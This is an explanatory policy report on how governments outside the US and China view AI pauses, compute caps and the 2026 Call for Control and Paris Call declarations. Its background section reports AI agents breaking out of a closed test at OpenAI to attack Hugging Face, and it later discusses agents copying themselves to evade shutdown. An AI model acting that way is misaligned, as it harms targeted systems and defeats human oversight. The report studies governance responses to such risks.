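# Middle powers, the Global South and limits on frontier AI: where governments stand on pauses and compute caps

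## Pauses, compute caps and compute thresholds

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies, most of them American, train these models on tens of thousands of specialised chips. The newest models can write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Since 2023 researchers, campaigners and, more recently, the heads of these companies have proposed halting this work, slowing it, or capping the computing power ("compute") that goes into a model. People usually treat these proposals as a matter for the United States and China, which have most of the chips and nearly all the leading developers.

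A worldwide limit on frontier AI would also bind countries other than the United States and China. Some of these are middle powers, which have real economic or diplomatic weight, such as France, Canada, Japan and South Korea. Others belong to the Global South, the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East taken as a political group. India and Brazil fit both descriptions. Many of these governments want AI models, data and computing power under their own control, an aim known as sovereign AI, and several are building very large data centres. Their statements about limits are hard to compare because officials use words like "pause" and "threshold" for quite different measures.

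### From the first summit to November 2026

Governments have discussed frontier AI at four summits, none of which adopted a limit on training. At Bletchley Park in England (November 2023), they acknowledged that frontier models could do serious harm. In Seoul (May 2024), sixteen companies promised to publish the level of risk they would find intolerable, and not to develop or deploy any model whose risk they could not keep below that level. The emphasis then moved towards investment and access at the summits in Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026), and the United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris statement.

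The question of whether to slow AI development returned in the summer of 2026. In July a swarm of AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) broke out of a closed cybersecurity test at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack. Later in July more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), they wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow the whole field deliberately, and asked Washington to support an international effort to build them. In September Dario Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, a leading AI developer, called for a slower rate of improvement in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He also mentioned similar, less severe incidents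 at Anthropic. Within a day the heads of OpenAI, Google's AI laboratory and xAI had agreed with him, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. The essayist Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump and Beijing both rejected the idea. Finland and Norway launched a joint statement, the Call for Control, on 21 September, and a second declaration, the Paris Call, followed on 9 November.

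### What a government could support

The oldest proposal is a moratorium, or pause, which would halt the development of models above some level for a set time or until somebody lifts it. The Future of Life Institute (2023), an American nonprofit, called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Hundreds of experts and entrepreneurs signed, according to Wired's *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT*. No major laboratory stopped. The Institute's later appeal has over 50,000 signatories, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. It would prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all intellectual work, until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public backs it.

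Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not learn much about the dangers of strong models from the weak ones they had. They can learn more from current models, and he now believes that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), he still calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

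Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei asks for pacing, which means slowing development so that safety work can keep up, without stopping it. The term covers a range of measures. The July letter asks for less than its title suggests, because its signatories want mechanisms for later and do not request a change of speed now, as the blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed Amodei's appeal but added that research itself was unlikely to slow, and that companies could withhold new abilities from the public instead, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding back a product while research continues is a much weaker measure than slowing the research.

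How long a measure delays AI progress also depends on which activity it slows. Amodei proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly better model to improve later models. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, tested this with a forecasting model that he and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project maintain. In the model, a rule that began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement would delay AI that fully automates AI research by a median of about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Postponing one large training run by six weeks, while all other research continued, would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days. These medians come from wide distributions, Lifland thinks the last figure is somewhat too low, and his group favours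 much stronger limits than Amodei does. The ordering still seems plausible, because developers who cannot start a large run can spend the six weeks on experiments. A halt that applies only to large runs may therefore delay progress by far less than its length suggests.

Lifland himself would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations describes an opposing fatalism in the industry, which holds that someone will eventually build whatever can be built, so an indefinite pause is impractical and the most anyone can do is slow development somewhat.

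A conditional halt falls between pacing and a moratorium. It begins only if a stated event occurs, such as a model showing a dangerous ability. The companies' promise in Seoul is a conditional halt. So is a proposal by Amodei, quoted by Lifland, to let governments block a model's release, or its training and use inside the company, if it poses an unacceptable risk to the public. Lifland supports this power but expects contested judgement calls, because the science of risk assessment cannot yet settle them. A government can therefore endorse a conditional halt without committing itself to much, as long as nobody has specified what event triggers it and who decides that the event has happened.

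A compute cap limits how much compute a developer may use to train a model, whereas a compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which training is still allowed but legal duties apply. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold at 10^25 operations. Above it, the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and the developer must test the model and report serious incidents. South Korea's AI law also has a threshold. A government could use the same number as a cap and forbid training above it, so readers can infer little about lawmakers' views on a pause from a figure such as 10^25 or 10^26 without knowing what the law does above that amount.

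Lifland prefers a cap on the total compute that a company devotes to AI research and development. Under a cap on each model, a company could still run as many smaller experiments as its chips allow. A cap on total research compute would count those too, but enforcers would need to see inside the company's data centres.

A capability threshold is a level of model ability, measured by tests, that triggers duties or consultation. Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the diplomacy platform AI Safety Connect, says in The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* that nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set their own thresholds. The companies have no common benchmark, and he accuses them of changing their thresholds as competition intensifies.

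Finally, a chip export quota is a limit that a supplier country sets on how many AI chips another country may buy. The United States included quotas in the export rule that ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* discussed in January 2025. A quota can limit a country's compute as strictly as a cap would, but the buyer has no say in it, and it does not limit the supplier's own developers.

### Counting training compute

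Caps and thresholds both depend on counting. One arithmetic operation by a chip is a FLOP, short for floating-point operation, and the training compute of a model is the total number of them over the whole run. Four quantities give the total:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × share of peak speed achieved × time

Computing capacity is usually measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. The research institute Epoch AI's dataset of AI supercomputers lists a planned campus in Abu Dhabi at 20 million H100-equivalents and 2 × 10^22 operations a second, or 10^15 per H100. Chips run well below their peak speed during training because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory and from one another. It is reasonable to assume they reach 35% of peak, though the real share varies from run to run.

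An H100 running at 35% of its peak of 10^15 operations per second performs about 2.7 × 10^21 operations in 90 days (7,776,000 seconds). Reaching 10^25 operations in that time therefore takes about 3,700 chips, and reaching 10^26 takes ten times as many. The last column of the table compares the 90-day figures with the world's total AI compute, which Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts at 17.1 million H100-equivalents.

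| Training run (FLOP) | H100s needed for 90 days | H100s needed for one year | Share of world total, 90-day run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^23 | 37 | 9 | 0.0002% |
| 10^25 | 3,700 | 910 | 0.02% |
| 10^26 | 37,000 | 9,100 | 0.2% |
| 10^27 | 370,000 | 91,000 | 2% |

The first row is there because Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) includes systems from 10^23 upward, a level at which training costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. A country may have several "large-scale" systems on that chart and none that reach the European threshold, which is a hundred times higher.

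The number of chips needed depends heavily on the assumptions. At 50% of peak performance, the 10^26 run needs about 26,000 chips instead of 37,000. Training time matters more, because a developer with a quarter of the chips can reach the same total by training for four times as long. An inspector who knows only how many chips a site holds can work out the largest run possible there in a given period, but cannot tell whether anyone has carried it out.

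A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated. Stanford HAI reports that world AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that continues, a training run of 10^26 operations will shrink within a year from 0.2% of the total to about 0.07%, and many more organisations will be able to afford one. Developers are also getting more capability from models of a given size. The same report gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which has nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) than xAI's Grok 4 but achieves comparable results on several benchmarks because its developers selected their training data more carefully. Smaller models usually take less compute to train, so a dangerous model might one day fall below a threshold that seemed safe when a legislature set it. This is the main argument for capability thresholds. The argument for compute thresholds is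 that a regulator can estimate compute before training begins, but nobody can test a model's capabilities until the model exists.

### Who holds the chips

Most commentators put the United States' share of the world's AI compute at 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. Miailhe used these figures in September 2026 without naming a source. A chart from the bank MUFG, *Estimated AI computing power, by country* (2026), has nearly the same figures, with another 5% for everyone else, and credits Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve. The split probably comes from Alex Haag's *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies*, a Federal Reserve note of 6 October 2025, which uses Epoch AI data up to July 2025 and gives 74% for the United States, 14% for China and 4.8% for the EU. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) had already put the American share at about 75% and the Chinese share at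 15% that spring. The figures quoted in autumn 2026 therefore describe the first half of 2025.

They also rest on a partial count. Haag's data cover an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and he calls the Chinese figures unreliable because China conceals much of its capacity and the statistics omit smuggled chips. Epoch AI has since used customs records and production data instead. Its estimate, dated 27 October 2026 in *Geopolitics of AI*, is that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The American share is nearly the same under both methods. China's share is more uncertain because Epoch AI's estimate of the chips smuggled in through 2025 ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median equal to roughly a third of China's total.

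All of these shares are based on where the chips are located. Counted by owner, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Chinese companies held just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. The difference matters to host countries because a government can inspect a data centre on its territory or cut its power, but a company in Seattle may decide what is trained there.

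Countries other than the United States and China have small shares of the world's AI compute, but even a small share can amount to many chips. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts Europe at roughly 5% today and forecasts that the rest of the world, excluding the United States and China, will overtake it at around 11%. Five per cent of 17.1 million H100-equivalents is about 855,000, enough on paper for 23 simultaneous runs of 10^26 FLOP, though in practice many owners share those chips and use them for other work. Some planned single sites are even larger. Epoch AI's supercomputer dataset lists plans for about 1.1 million H100-equivalents at Jamnagar in India by 2027 and 1.3 million at a French campus by 2028. Developers do not always complete such plans on time, or at all, but either site would let its host country easily reach the levels of compute that caps and thresholds concern.

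### Six positions, and how to read silence

Governments rarely endorse one of these limits by name. Their statements fit, with some forcing, on a scale of six positions.

| Position | Evidence that puts a government there |
| --- | --- |
| Opposes limits | Officials have spoken or voted against a pause, a cap or a slower pace |
| Has said nothing | A search, with its date, turned up no statement on the question |
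| Supports testing and reporting | The government backs evaluations, incident reports or duties above a threshold, while training goes ahead |
| Supports a slower pace | It endorses slowing frontier development on purpose, without a stop |
| Supports a halt under stated conditions | It would stop development if a named event occurred |
| Supports a halt or cap now | It backs a moratorium, or a binding upper limit on training compute, without waiting for a trigger |

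A compute threshold belongs in the third row, whatever its size. So does membership of the international network of AI safety institutes, in which Miailhe lists Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore. Those governments have agreed to work together on testing, which doesn't show that they want anyone to slow down. Chip export quotas have no row, since a state may impose them to stay ahead of a rival while its own companies train without limit. If a government has signed a joint text, its position is taken from the wording, and a minister's warmer remarks at the signing are attributed only to the minister. Some governments will hold two positions at once, such as opposing a halt today but accepting one under certain conditions.

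Entries for governments with no recorded statement are the hardest to interpret. Finding no statement does not mean that a government opposes or consents to limits. A ministry may never have faced the question, may leave it to a regional body such as the African Union, or may have answered it in a language or forum that the search did not cover. Such an entry is therefore only as reliable as the search behind it, and it needs a date. The positions below are as of early December 2026. The date matters because in June the attack on Hugging Face had not yet happened. By December it had, and there had also been two joint declarations to sign, although a government that did not sign may not have been invited to.

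## The joint declarations of September and November 2026

Finland and Norway launched the Call for Control on 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly. France hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call on 9 November. According to the official lists of 21 September and 10 November, 24 countries had signed at least one of the two declarations. Neither text contains a pause or a compute cap, but each has one passage that comes close to a conditional halt.

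### What the Call for Control asks for

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, told Norwegian media that he and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, were responding to concerns that people in AI companies had raised, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the full text, a short preamble and three numbered requests. In the preamble, the leaders refer to AI systems that recently got around test safeguards and broke into real systems. They also cite warnings from scientists and executives that development could outrun society's ability to manage the risks. They want stronger oversight without widening the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. Although the leaders treat the speed of development as part of the problem, none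 of their three requests concerns it.

The leaders first ask companies to develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. Only a government can make testing mandatory, and the signatories do not undertake to pass such a law. They also do not say what should happen to a model that fails. A rule requiring tests before release would also do little about accidents during the tests. OpenAI was still testing its agents when they attacked Hugging Face in July. The leaders ask for less access than Amodei had just proposed, which was to let outside evaluators see roughly what an employee sees, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*.

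Second, the leaders ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation. This access matters most to countries without a large AI industry, because a government with no evaluators of its own must rely on developers' claims about what their models can do. The request would spread the ability to test models, but it does not cover access to chips or to the models themselves.

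The third appeal in the Call for Control, which has attracted the most attention, is for UN member states to build on existing international mechanisms and explore creating an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews. That agency's inspectors check whether states are keeping to the nuclear material agreements they have signed, but it cannot order a reactor to close. An AI agency built the same way could verify a compute cap if states agreed on one, but the Call for Control does not propose a cap.

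The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) describes the leaders as urging binding safety measures. That fairly describes mandatory testing, but no signatory took on a binding obligation. The Hindustan Times (2026) reports more precisely that the Call creates no UN agency or global testing regime and does not specify thresholds for intervention. Governments would have to negotiate all of this.

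### Whether a meeting of states amounts to a conditional halt

A conditional halt needs a stated event, someone to decide that the event has happened, and an obligation to stop. The third request refers to capability thresholds but does not specify any. The new institution could perhaps decide when a model had crossed one, because it would set standards and enable verification. There is no obligation to stop, and crossing a threshold would lead only to a meeting.

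Suppose the institution existed and had set a threshold for models that can break into well-defended computer networks without human help. A developer finds in testing that its new model can do this and reports the result. The institution's experts confirm it, and states send delegates to discuss it. The Call for Control would not require the developer to stop training during the talks, or afterwards if the delegates failed to agree. The delegates could decide on a halt, but the government of the country where the developer operates would have to enforce it. For nearly all frontier developers that means the United States or China, and neither had signed.

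The companies' promise in Seoul is stronger as written because it included an obligation to stop, but letting each company choose its own level of intolerable risk weakened it.

There is still a reasonable case for giving the clause more weight. A conditional halt could not work without agreed thresholds and a means of verification, so a government that wants a halt might sign in order to get them built. But a government opposed to any halt could sign just as sincerely, since it would be agreeing only to explore an institution that might one day call a meeting, so a signature does not show which position a government holds. In the terms defined earlier, the clause describes a capability threshold that triggers consultation. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* gives much the same reading and notes that the leaders do not suggest a slowdown outright.

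Two statements by the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, support this reading. He welcomed the initiative on the day of its launch and urged member states to explore the proposed institution, in nearly the same words as the signatories, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). A day later, in his farewell address to world leaders, he separately asked for "responsible pacing" of AI, as the Future of Life Institute's president recounts (Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*).

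### Who signed the Call for Control

The official text has 22 names. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) counts 22 leaders from 20 countries, which is right because two of them are Finnish and Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission. Other sources give different numbers of countries. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives 21, and the Future of Life Institute gives 22.

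Eleven of the twenty signatories are European: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain. The other nine are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Foreign ministers signed for Bahrain, Türkiye and the Emirates, and heads of state or government signed for the rest. No Latin American country signed. The Straits Times calls Singapore the only Asian country involved, which is true only if Kazakhstan and the Gulf states do not count as Asian.

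Von der Leyen signed for the European Commission, although several newspapers list the European Union as a signatory. Only eight of the EU's 27 member states were on the list at launch, and her signature does not show that the other 19, including France, support the declaration.

Stanciuc notes that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were all absent at launch. So were South Korea, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Nigeria. The statement stayed open to other leaders, but who joined later is hard to establish. A press list of 24 September included France, Austria, Luxembourg and Romania but left out Bahrain and Denmark, both original signatories, so it was either incomplete or wrong. More than 30 leaders were said to have joined by late October, but a search in early December found no source for that number and no official list later than 21 September. These absences are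 therefore certain only for the day of the launch, and France's later position is the most doubtful.

Singapore explained its signature more fully than most. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong wrote on 22 September that his country wanted to use AI to benefit its people and had to guard against the risks as AI became more powerful. He argued that safeguards would work only with international cooperation because those risks cross borders. According to CNA, he also wanted to find practical ways to "bring more countries along". This may help explain why Singapore accepted such general wording, since a text with a cap would probably have had fewer signatures.

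Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, added that cooperation needed practical work behind it. She pointed to the Singapore AI Safety Institute, which helps develop tools for evaluating models, and argued that safety capabilities must advance alongside AI capabilities. A government could follow this principle by slowing AI development, as in pacing, or by speeding up safety work. Teo's examples all involve speeding up safety work, which suits Singapore because it has an institute that can supply tests but no frontier developer that it could order to slow down.

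### What the Paris Call commits its signatories to

President Emmanuel Macron hosted the November meeting at the Élysée Palace on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. About 50 people took part, many by video, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion, but the United States did not sign.

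Unlike the September text, the Paris Call was signed by companies as well as governments. The full version, published on the Dutch government's website as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), has three commitments.

Under the first, policymakers, researchers and developers will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The framework should cover misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the risk that people lose control of a model. The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold testing protocols, benchmarks and stress-test results.

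The second commitment, on responsibility, is that signatories will ensure strict compliance with safety standards that "competent national authorities" have established or recognised, throughout a model's life. How much this requires of developers depends on the standards in each country, and where there are none, they have nothing to comply with. Policymakers also recognise that the law should make clear who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage across borders.

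Developers also promise here to disclose what their models can do, along with known limitations and risks. They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in keeping with existing arrangements, which is a weaker commitment than the mandatory testing in the Call for Control. They acknowledge the danger that users will remove safeguards from models whose weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) are public, but want to preserve the benefits of publishing weights.

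The third commitment covers warnings. The signatories support rapid alert systems and want to share timely information about serious incidents, including early signs of serious harm. Policymakers promise confidential channels through which employees can report systemic risks without fear of retaliation.

### The shutdown clause

The passage that comes closest to a halt is one of the developers' promises. In the copy from Government.nl, they undertake to build in a way to stop models "within their control", including models still in training or used only by their own staff, with measures such as "restrictions, pauses or shutdowns". The clause covers stages that the September leaders left out when they asked for testing before deployment. It seems meant for attacks like the one on Hugging Face.

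But the developers promise only to have a way of stopping. They do not say when they would use it, and no government gains the right to make them use it. In the Call for Control, signatories envisage thresholds but no duty to stop when a model crosses one. A conditional halt would need thresholds, a way of stopping, and a rule connecting the two, and no government offered such a rule in either text.

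The words "within their control" limit the clause further. A company can switch off a model on its own servers but not a copy that someone else has downloaded, so the promise is weaker for developers that publish their models' weights. It would also fail against agents that had copied themselves to machines elsewhere, one of the cases in which a shutdown would matter most.

Official copies of the Paris Call differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as the urgent areas for results. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch copy add verification. The addition is of some interest because outsiders would have to verify any limit on training, but its significance is limited because it appears only in a summary of the day's discussions and not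 in the commitments.

### Who signed the Paris Call

On 9 November the Prime Minister of Canada listed six states as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The list also includes four civil society organisations, among them LawZero, computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's safety organisation, and AI Safety Connect, for which Nicolas Miailhe signed.

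A day later, Government.nl listed nine states, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also listed nine companies, no longer including Sakana AI, and no civil society organisations. It is unclear whether Sakana AI withdrew or the compiler left it out. A search in early December found no official list later than the one from 10 November, and the declaration remained open to new endorsements.

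The table shows whether the countries most relevant to this report were on each of the two dated lists. "No" means only that the country was not on the list that day.

| Country | Call for Control, 21 September | Paris Call, 10 November |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Canada | Yes | Yes |
| Bahrain | Yes (foreign minister) | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes (foreign minister) | No |
| Singapore | Yes | No |
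| Kenya, South Africa | Yes | No |
| France | No | Yes |
| Japan | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom | No | Yes |
| Sierra Leone | No | Yes |
| South Korea, India, Brazil | No | No |
| Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Nigeria | No | No |

Only five countries joined both declarations: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. The Paris Call cites the Call for Control as part of its groundwork, but most governments that joined the September declaration had not joined the Paris Call by 10 November. It is unclear whether France invited them, so their absence is weak evidence of disagreement.

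Among the leaders who took part, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the expertise of his country's AI Security Institute and planned to make AI a priority of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, wanted closer exchanges on risk assessment and stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. The Paris Call allows for such differences, since it leaves the standards to national authorities.

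### The objection that both texts are too weak

Campaigners quickly criticised both declarations. Aguirre welcomed that week's appeals for pacing and coordination but said practical solutions were needed. He wanted every country to license AI companies before they develop a system and again before they release it, make executives criminally liable for significant harm, and bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from its market. He also asked for a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, above all recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Mark Brakel, the Institute's director of policy, responded to the Call for Control on 28 September, calling in the title for immediate limits on the use of recursive self-improvement.

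Most of the measures on Aguirre's list do not depend on a new UN institution. A government can pass a liability law or close its market without waiting for Washington or Beijing, but neither declaration contains a promise to do so. States that describe the risks as serious and urgent can fairly be criticized for that omission. However, a small country might not gain much by acting alone, because a developer could give up that market and carry on training.

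Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, objected to the choice of remedy. He argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that politicians are losing control of companies, not of a technology, and that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He thinks the EU and the United States could already act by enforcing European law and existing laws against hacking. He expects that the threat of prison for executives or fines in the billions would quickly end the irresponsible behaviour. His remedy would punish a company for an attack like the one in July but would not limit how powerful a model it may train.

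The French AI safety group CeSIA complained that the Paris Call is too weak, as Stanciuc reports. Its signatories did not agree on shared limits to risk, so each developer can still decide what is too dangerous. The French presidency's announcement includes no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* questions how anyone will enforce the commitments, and how much they can achieve while the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta stay out.

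The best defence of the wording is probably that general language brings in more countries. The signatories gave up stronger language and got a longer list, with governments as different as those of Kazakhstan, Kenya and Germany. The list did not include the two countries that matter most for a halt, and milder wording probably would not have brought them in either. Two days before the launch, Donald Trump vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry, according to The Jakarta Post, and at the UN he rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

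The Paris Call is less open to the criticism that it leaves out the Americans, because Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it. These companies, among the most important American developers, accepted the shutdown clause although their government did not. Their promises are voluntary, however, and they could have made them without any government's involvement.

### Where the declarations belong on the scale of positions

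Both texts belong in the third position, support for testing and reporting. The September declaration comes near the fourth, support for a slower pace, when it cites the warnings about speed and welcomes "recently launched initiatives" to manage the risks. It does not name the initiatives. A government could have signed believing that this meant Amodei's appeal for a slower pace, then nine days old, or something equally recent that had nothing to do with pace, such as the draft code of conduct that Microsoft published on 14 September. Norway and Finland have asked for slower development on their own, but they did not put that request in the joint text.

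The shutdown clause does not move the Paris Call to the fifth position, a halt under stated conditions, because the developers, not the governments, make the promise, and they state no conditions. Signing either declaration therefore puts a government in at least the third row. A signatory may still hold a stronger position, as Norway does, or oppose a pause, since a government can support every test in both texts and still want training to continue at full speed.

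## Smaller states that asked for slower development

Norway was the only smaller state to go beyond calls for testing and oversight and ask for a slower pace, and it did so in cautious terms. A search in early December 2026 found no smaller state that had endorsed a moratorium or a compute cap. The search covered the lists of signatories to the two declarations, and round-ups and press reports of the UN General Assembly's general debate in September and the Security Council's meeting on AI on 23 September. It did not cover the full text of every speech, so it could have missed a statement in favour of a pause.

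### Norway: a pace that allows control

Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre first spoke about the matter a few days before the UN meetings, after more than a thousand AI workers and the heads of three American companies had warned about the speed of development. He told the news agency NTB that the government would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of what they made. He was already calling colleagues abroad about a political response, according to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026).

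The comparison is fair as far as responsibility goes, since a government that ignored such a warning from an arms maker would look negligent. It is less useful as a guide to what Norway should do, because Norway can refuse an arms maker an export licence but has no similar power over companies in California. Støre himself stressed that the companies were American. He also didn't explain what stepping in would involve, which could be anything from an inspection to a closure.

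On 21 September, the day of the Call for Control, he said that the most advanced models must develop at a pace that ensures people keep control, according to *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026), an article for the Norwegian broadcaster NRK. This is the strongest evidence for placing Norway in the fourth position, support for a slower pace. But the article paraphrases him, and he did not specify a rate, a deadline or who would judge whether control had slipped. Someone who believed that companies already had their models under control could agree with him without changing anything. He probably meant more than that, because he was responding to executives who doubted that they could keep control at the current pace.

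Støre also described the Call for Control as stronger than its text supports. Digi.no's *Norge tar initiativ til internasjonal KI-kontroll* (2026) reports that he told NTB companies must have routines for internal control and inspection, and must be able to stop potentially dangerous development and raise the alarm. The Call's three requests do not mention stopping development. His version resembles the shutdown clause that companies accepted in Paris seven weeks later, and it falls short of a conditional halt for the same reason that clause does.

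His comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency was also more ambitious than the Call. He argued that because nuclear technology can produce power or a weapon, the world agreed a non-proliferation treaty and set up an agency with routines and controls. (The agency came first, in 1957, and the treaty opened for signature in 1968.) The treaty is what binds states, so a body that only set standards and convened meetings would be much weaker. The nuclear precedent also has a drawback for poorer countries, since the treaty let five states keep their weapons while the other parties promised not to acquire any.

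Støre accepted that progress depended heavily on China and the United States. When NTB asked about Donald Trump's opposition to regulation, he answered that one cannot begin by giving up. He left open whether the UN or a regional body should take the work forward, and he put some hope in the G7, the group of large rich democracies, because an agreement there would include the United States. His minister for digitalisation, Torgeir Micaelsen, conceded on NRK that it was fair to ask what an appeal changes, but he saw no alternative to diplomacy when a few companies in a few countries control the research frontier.

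### Finland: cooperation preferred to slowing

Finland launched the Call with Norway. At the launch, President Alexander Stubb said that AI would matter more than any other technology in human history and that people should be in the driver's seat. He named three options, which were to compete, cooperate or slow development, and he chose cooperation, so his remarks don't support counting Finland among the states that asked for slower development.

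Stubb may not oppose a slowdown. He did not call slowing harmful or impossible, and his options overlap, because governments could slow frontier AI worldwide only by cooperating. Still, he had the chance to ask for a slowdown and recommended something else. According to Aguirre, he pressed for stronger controls at the General Assembly the next day, which fits the third position, support for testing and reporting.

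### Small states at the General Assembly

AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the UN General Assembly's general debate, up from five statements four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Most of the small and poor states that the search found wanted access to the technology and a say in the rules.

The Caribbean speeches are typical. Mia Mottley, prime minister of Barbados, said that AI would affect every state, so every state should have the opportunity to shape the rules for it (Jahangir and Hendrix, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, 2026). Belize's prime minister, John Briceño, warned that badly governed AI could displace workers, expose critical systems and leave developing countries dependent on technologies and rules "designed elsewhere" (The Straits Times, *At UN,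 developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future*, 2026). Geoffrey Hanley, acting prime minister of Saint Kitts and Nevis, said that real access requires, among other things, computing power, data, skills, energy and investment (SKN Pulse, *The Next Great Divide Must Not Be Digital*, 2026). A state that wants more computing power for itself could still favour a limit on the largest training runs, but none of the three leaders proposed one in the passages reported.

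The search found no statement from a Pacific island state on the pace of AI. This absence is weak evidence of their views, because the round-ups focus on larger countries.

Singapore rejected a halt five days after its prime minister signed the Call for Control. On 26 September its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the Assembly that "the genie is already out of the bottle" and argued that superpower competition and commercial incentives made halting development unrealistic, according to Yeni Şafak's *Singapore at UN warns AI outpacing safeguards amid global risks*. He compared AI to a fast car that needs good brakes, meaning rigorous testing, clear limits on autonomous systems and ways for people to intervene. He did not argue that a halt would be undesirable, so Singapore might answer differently if Washington and Beijing agreed to one.

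Ireland's Taoiseach (prime minister), Micheál Martin, said on 21 September that "quite a number of states are now quite concerned", as quoted in The Journal's *‘We will slow down as much as necessary’*, but he proposed no remedy. He signed the Call that day, as did Iceland's prime minister, Kristrún Frostadóttir. Slovenia was on neither declaration's official list. A search that did not cover the national press of Iceland or Slovenia found no separate statement on slowing from either country.

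### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

France used its presidency of the Council to convene a meeting on frontier AI, which its foreign minister chaired. It was the Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of control. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told members that "the dangers are real and imminent", according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

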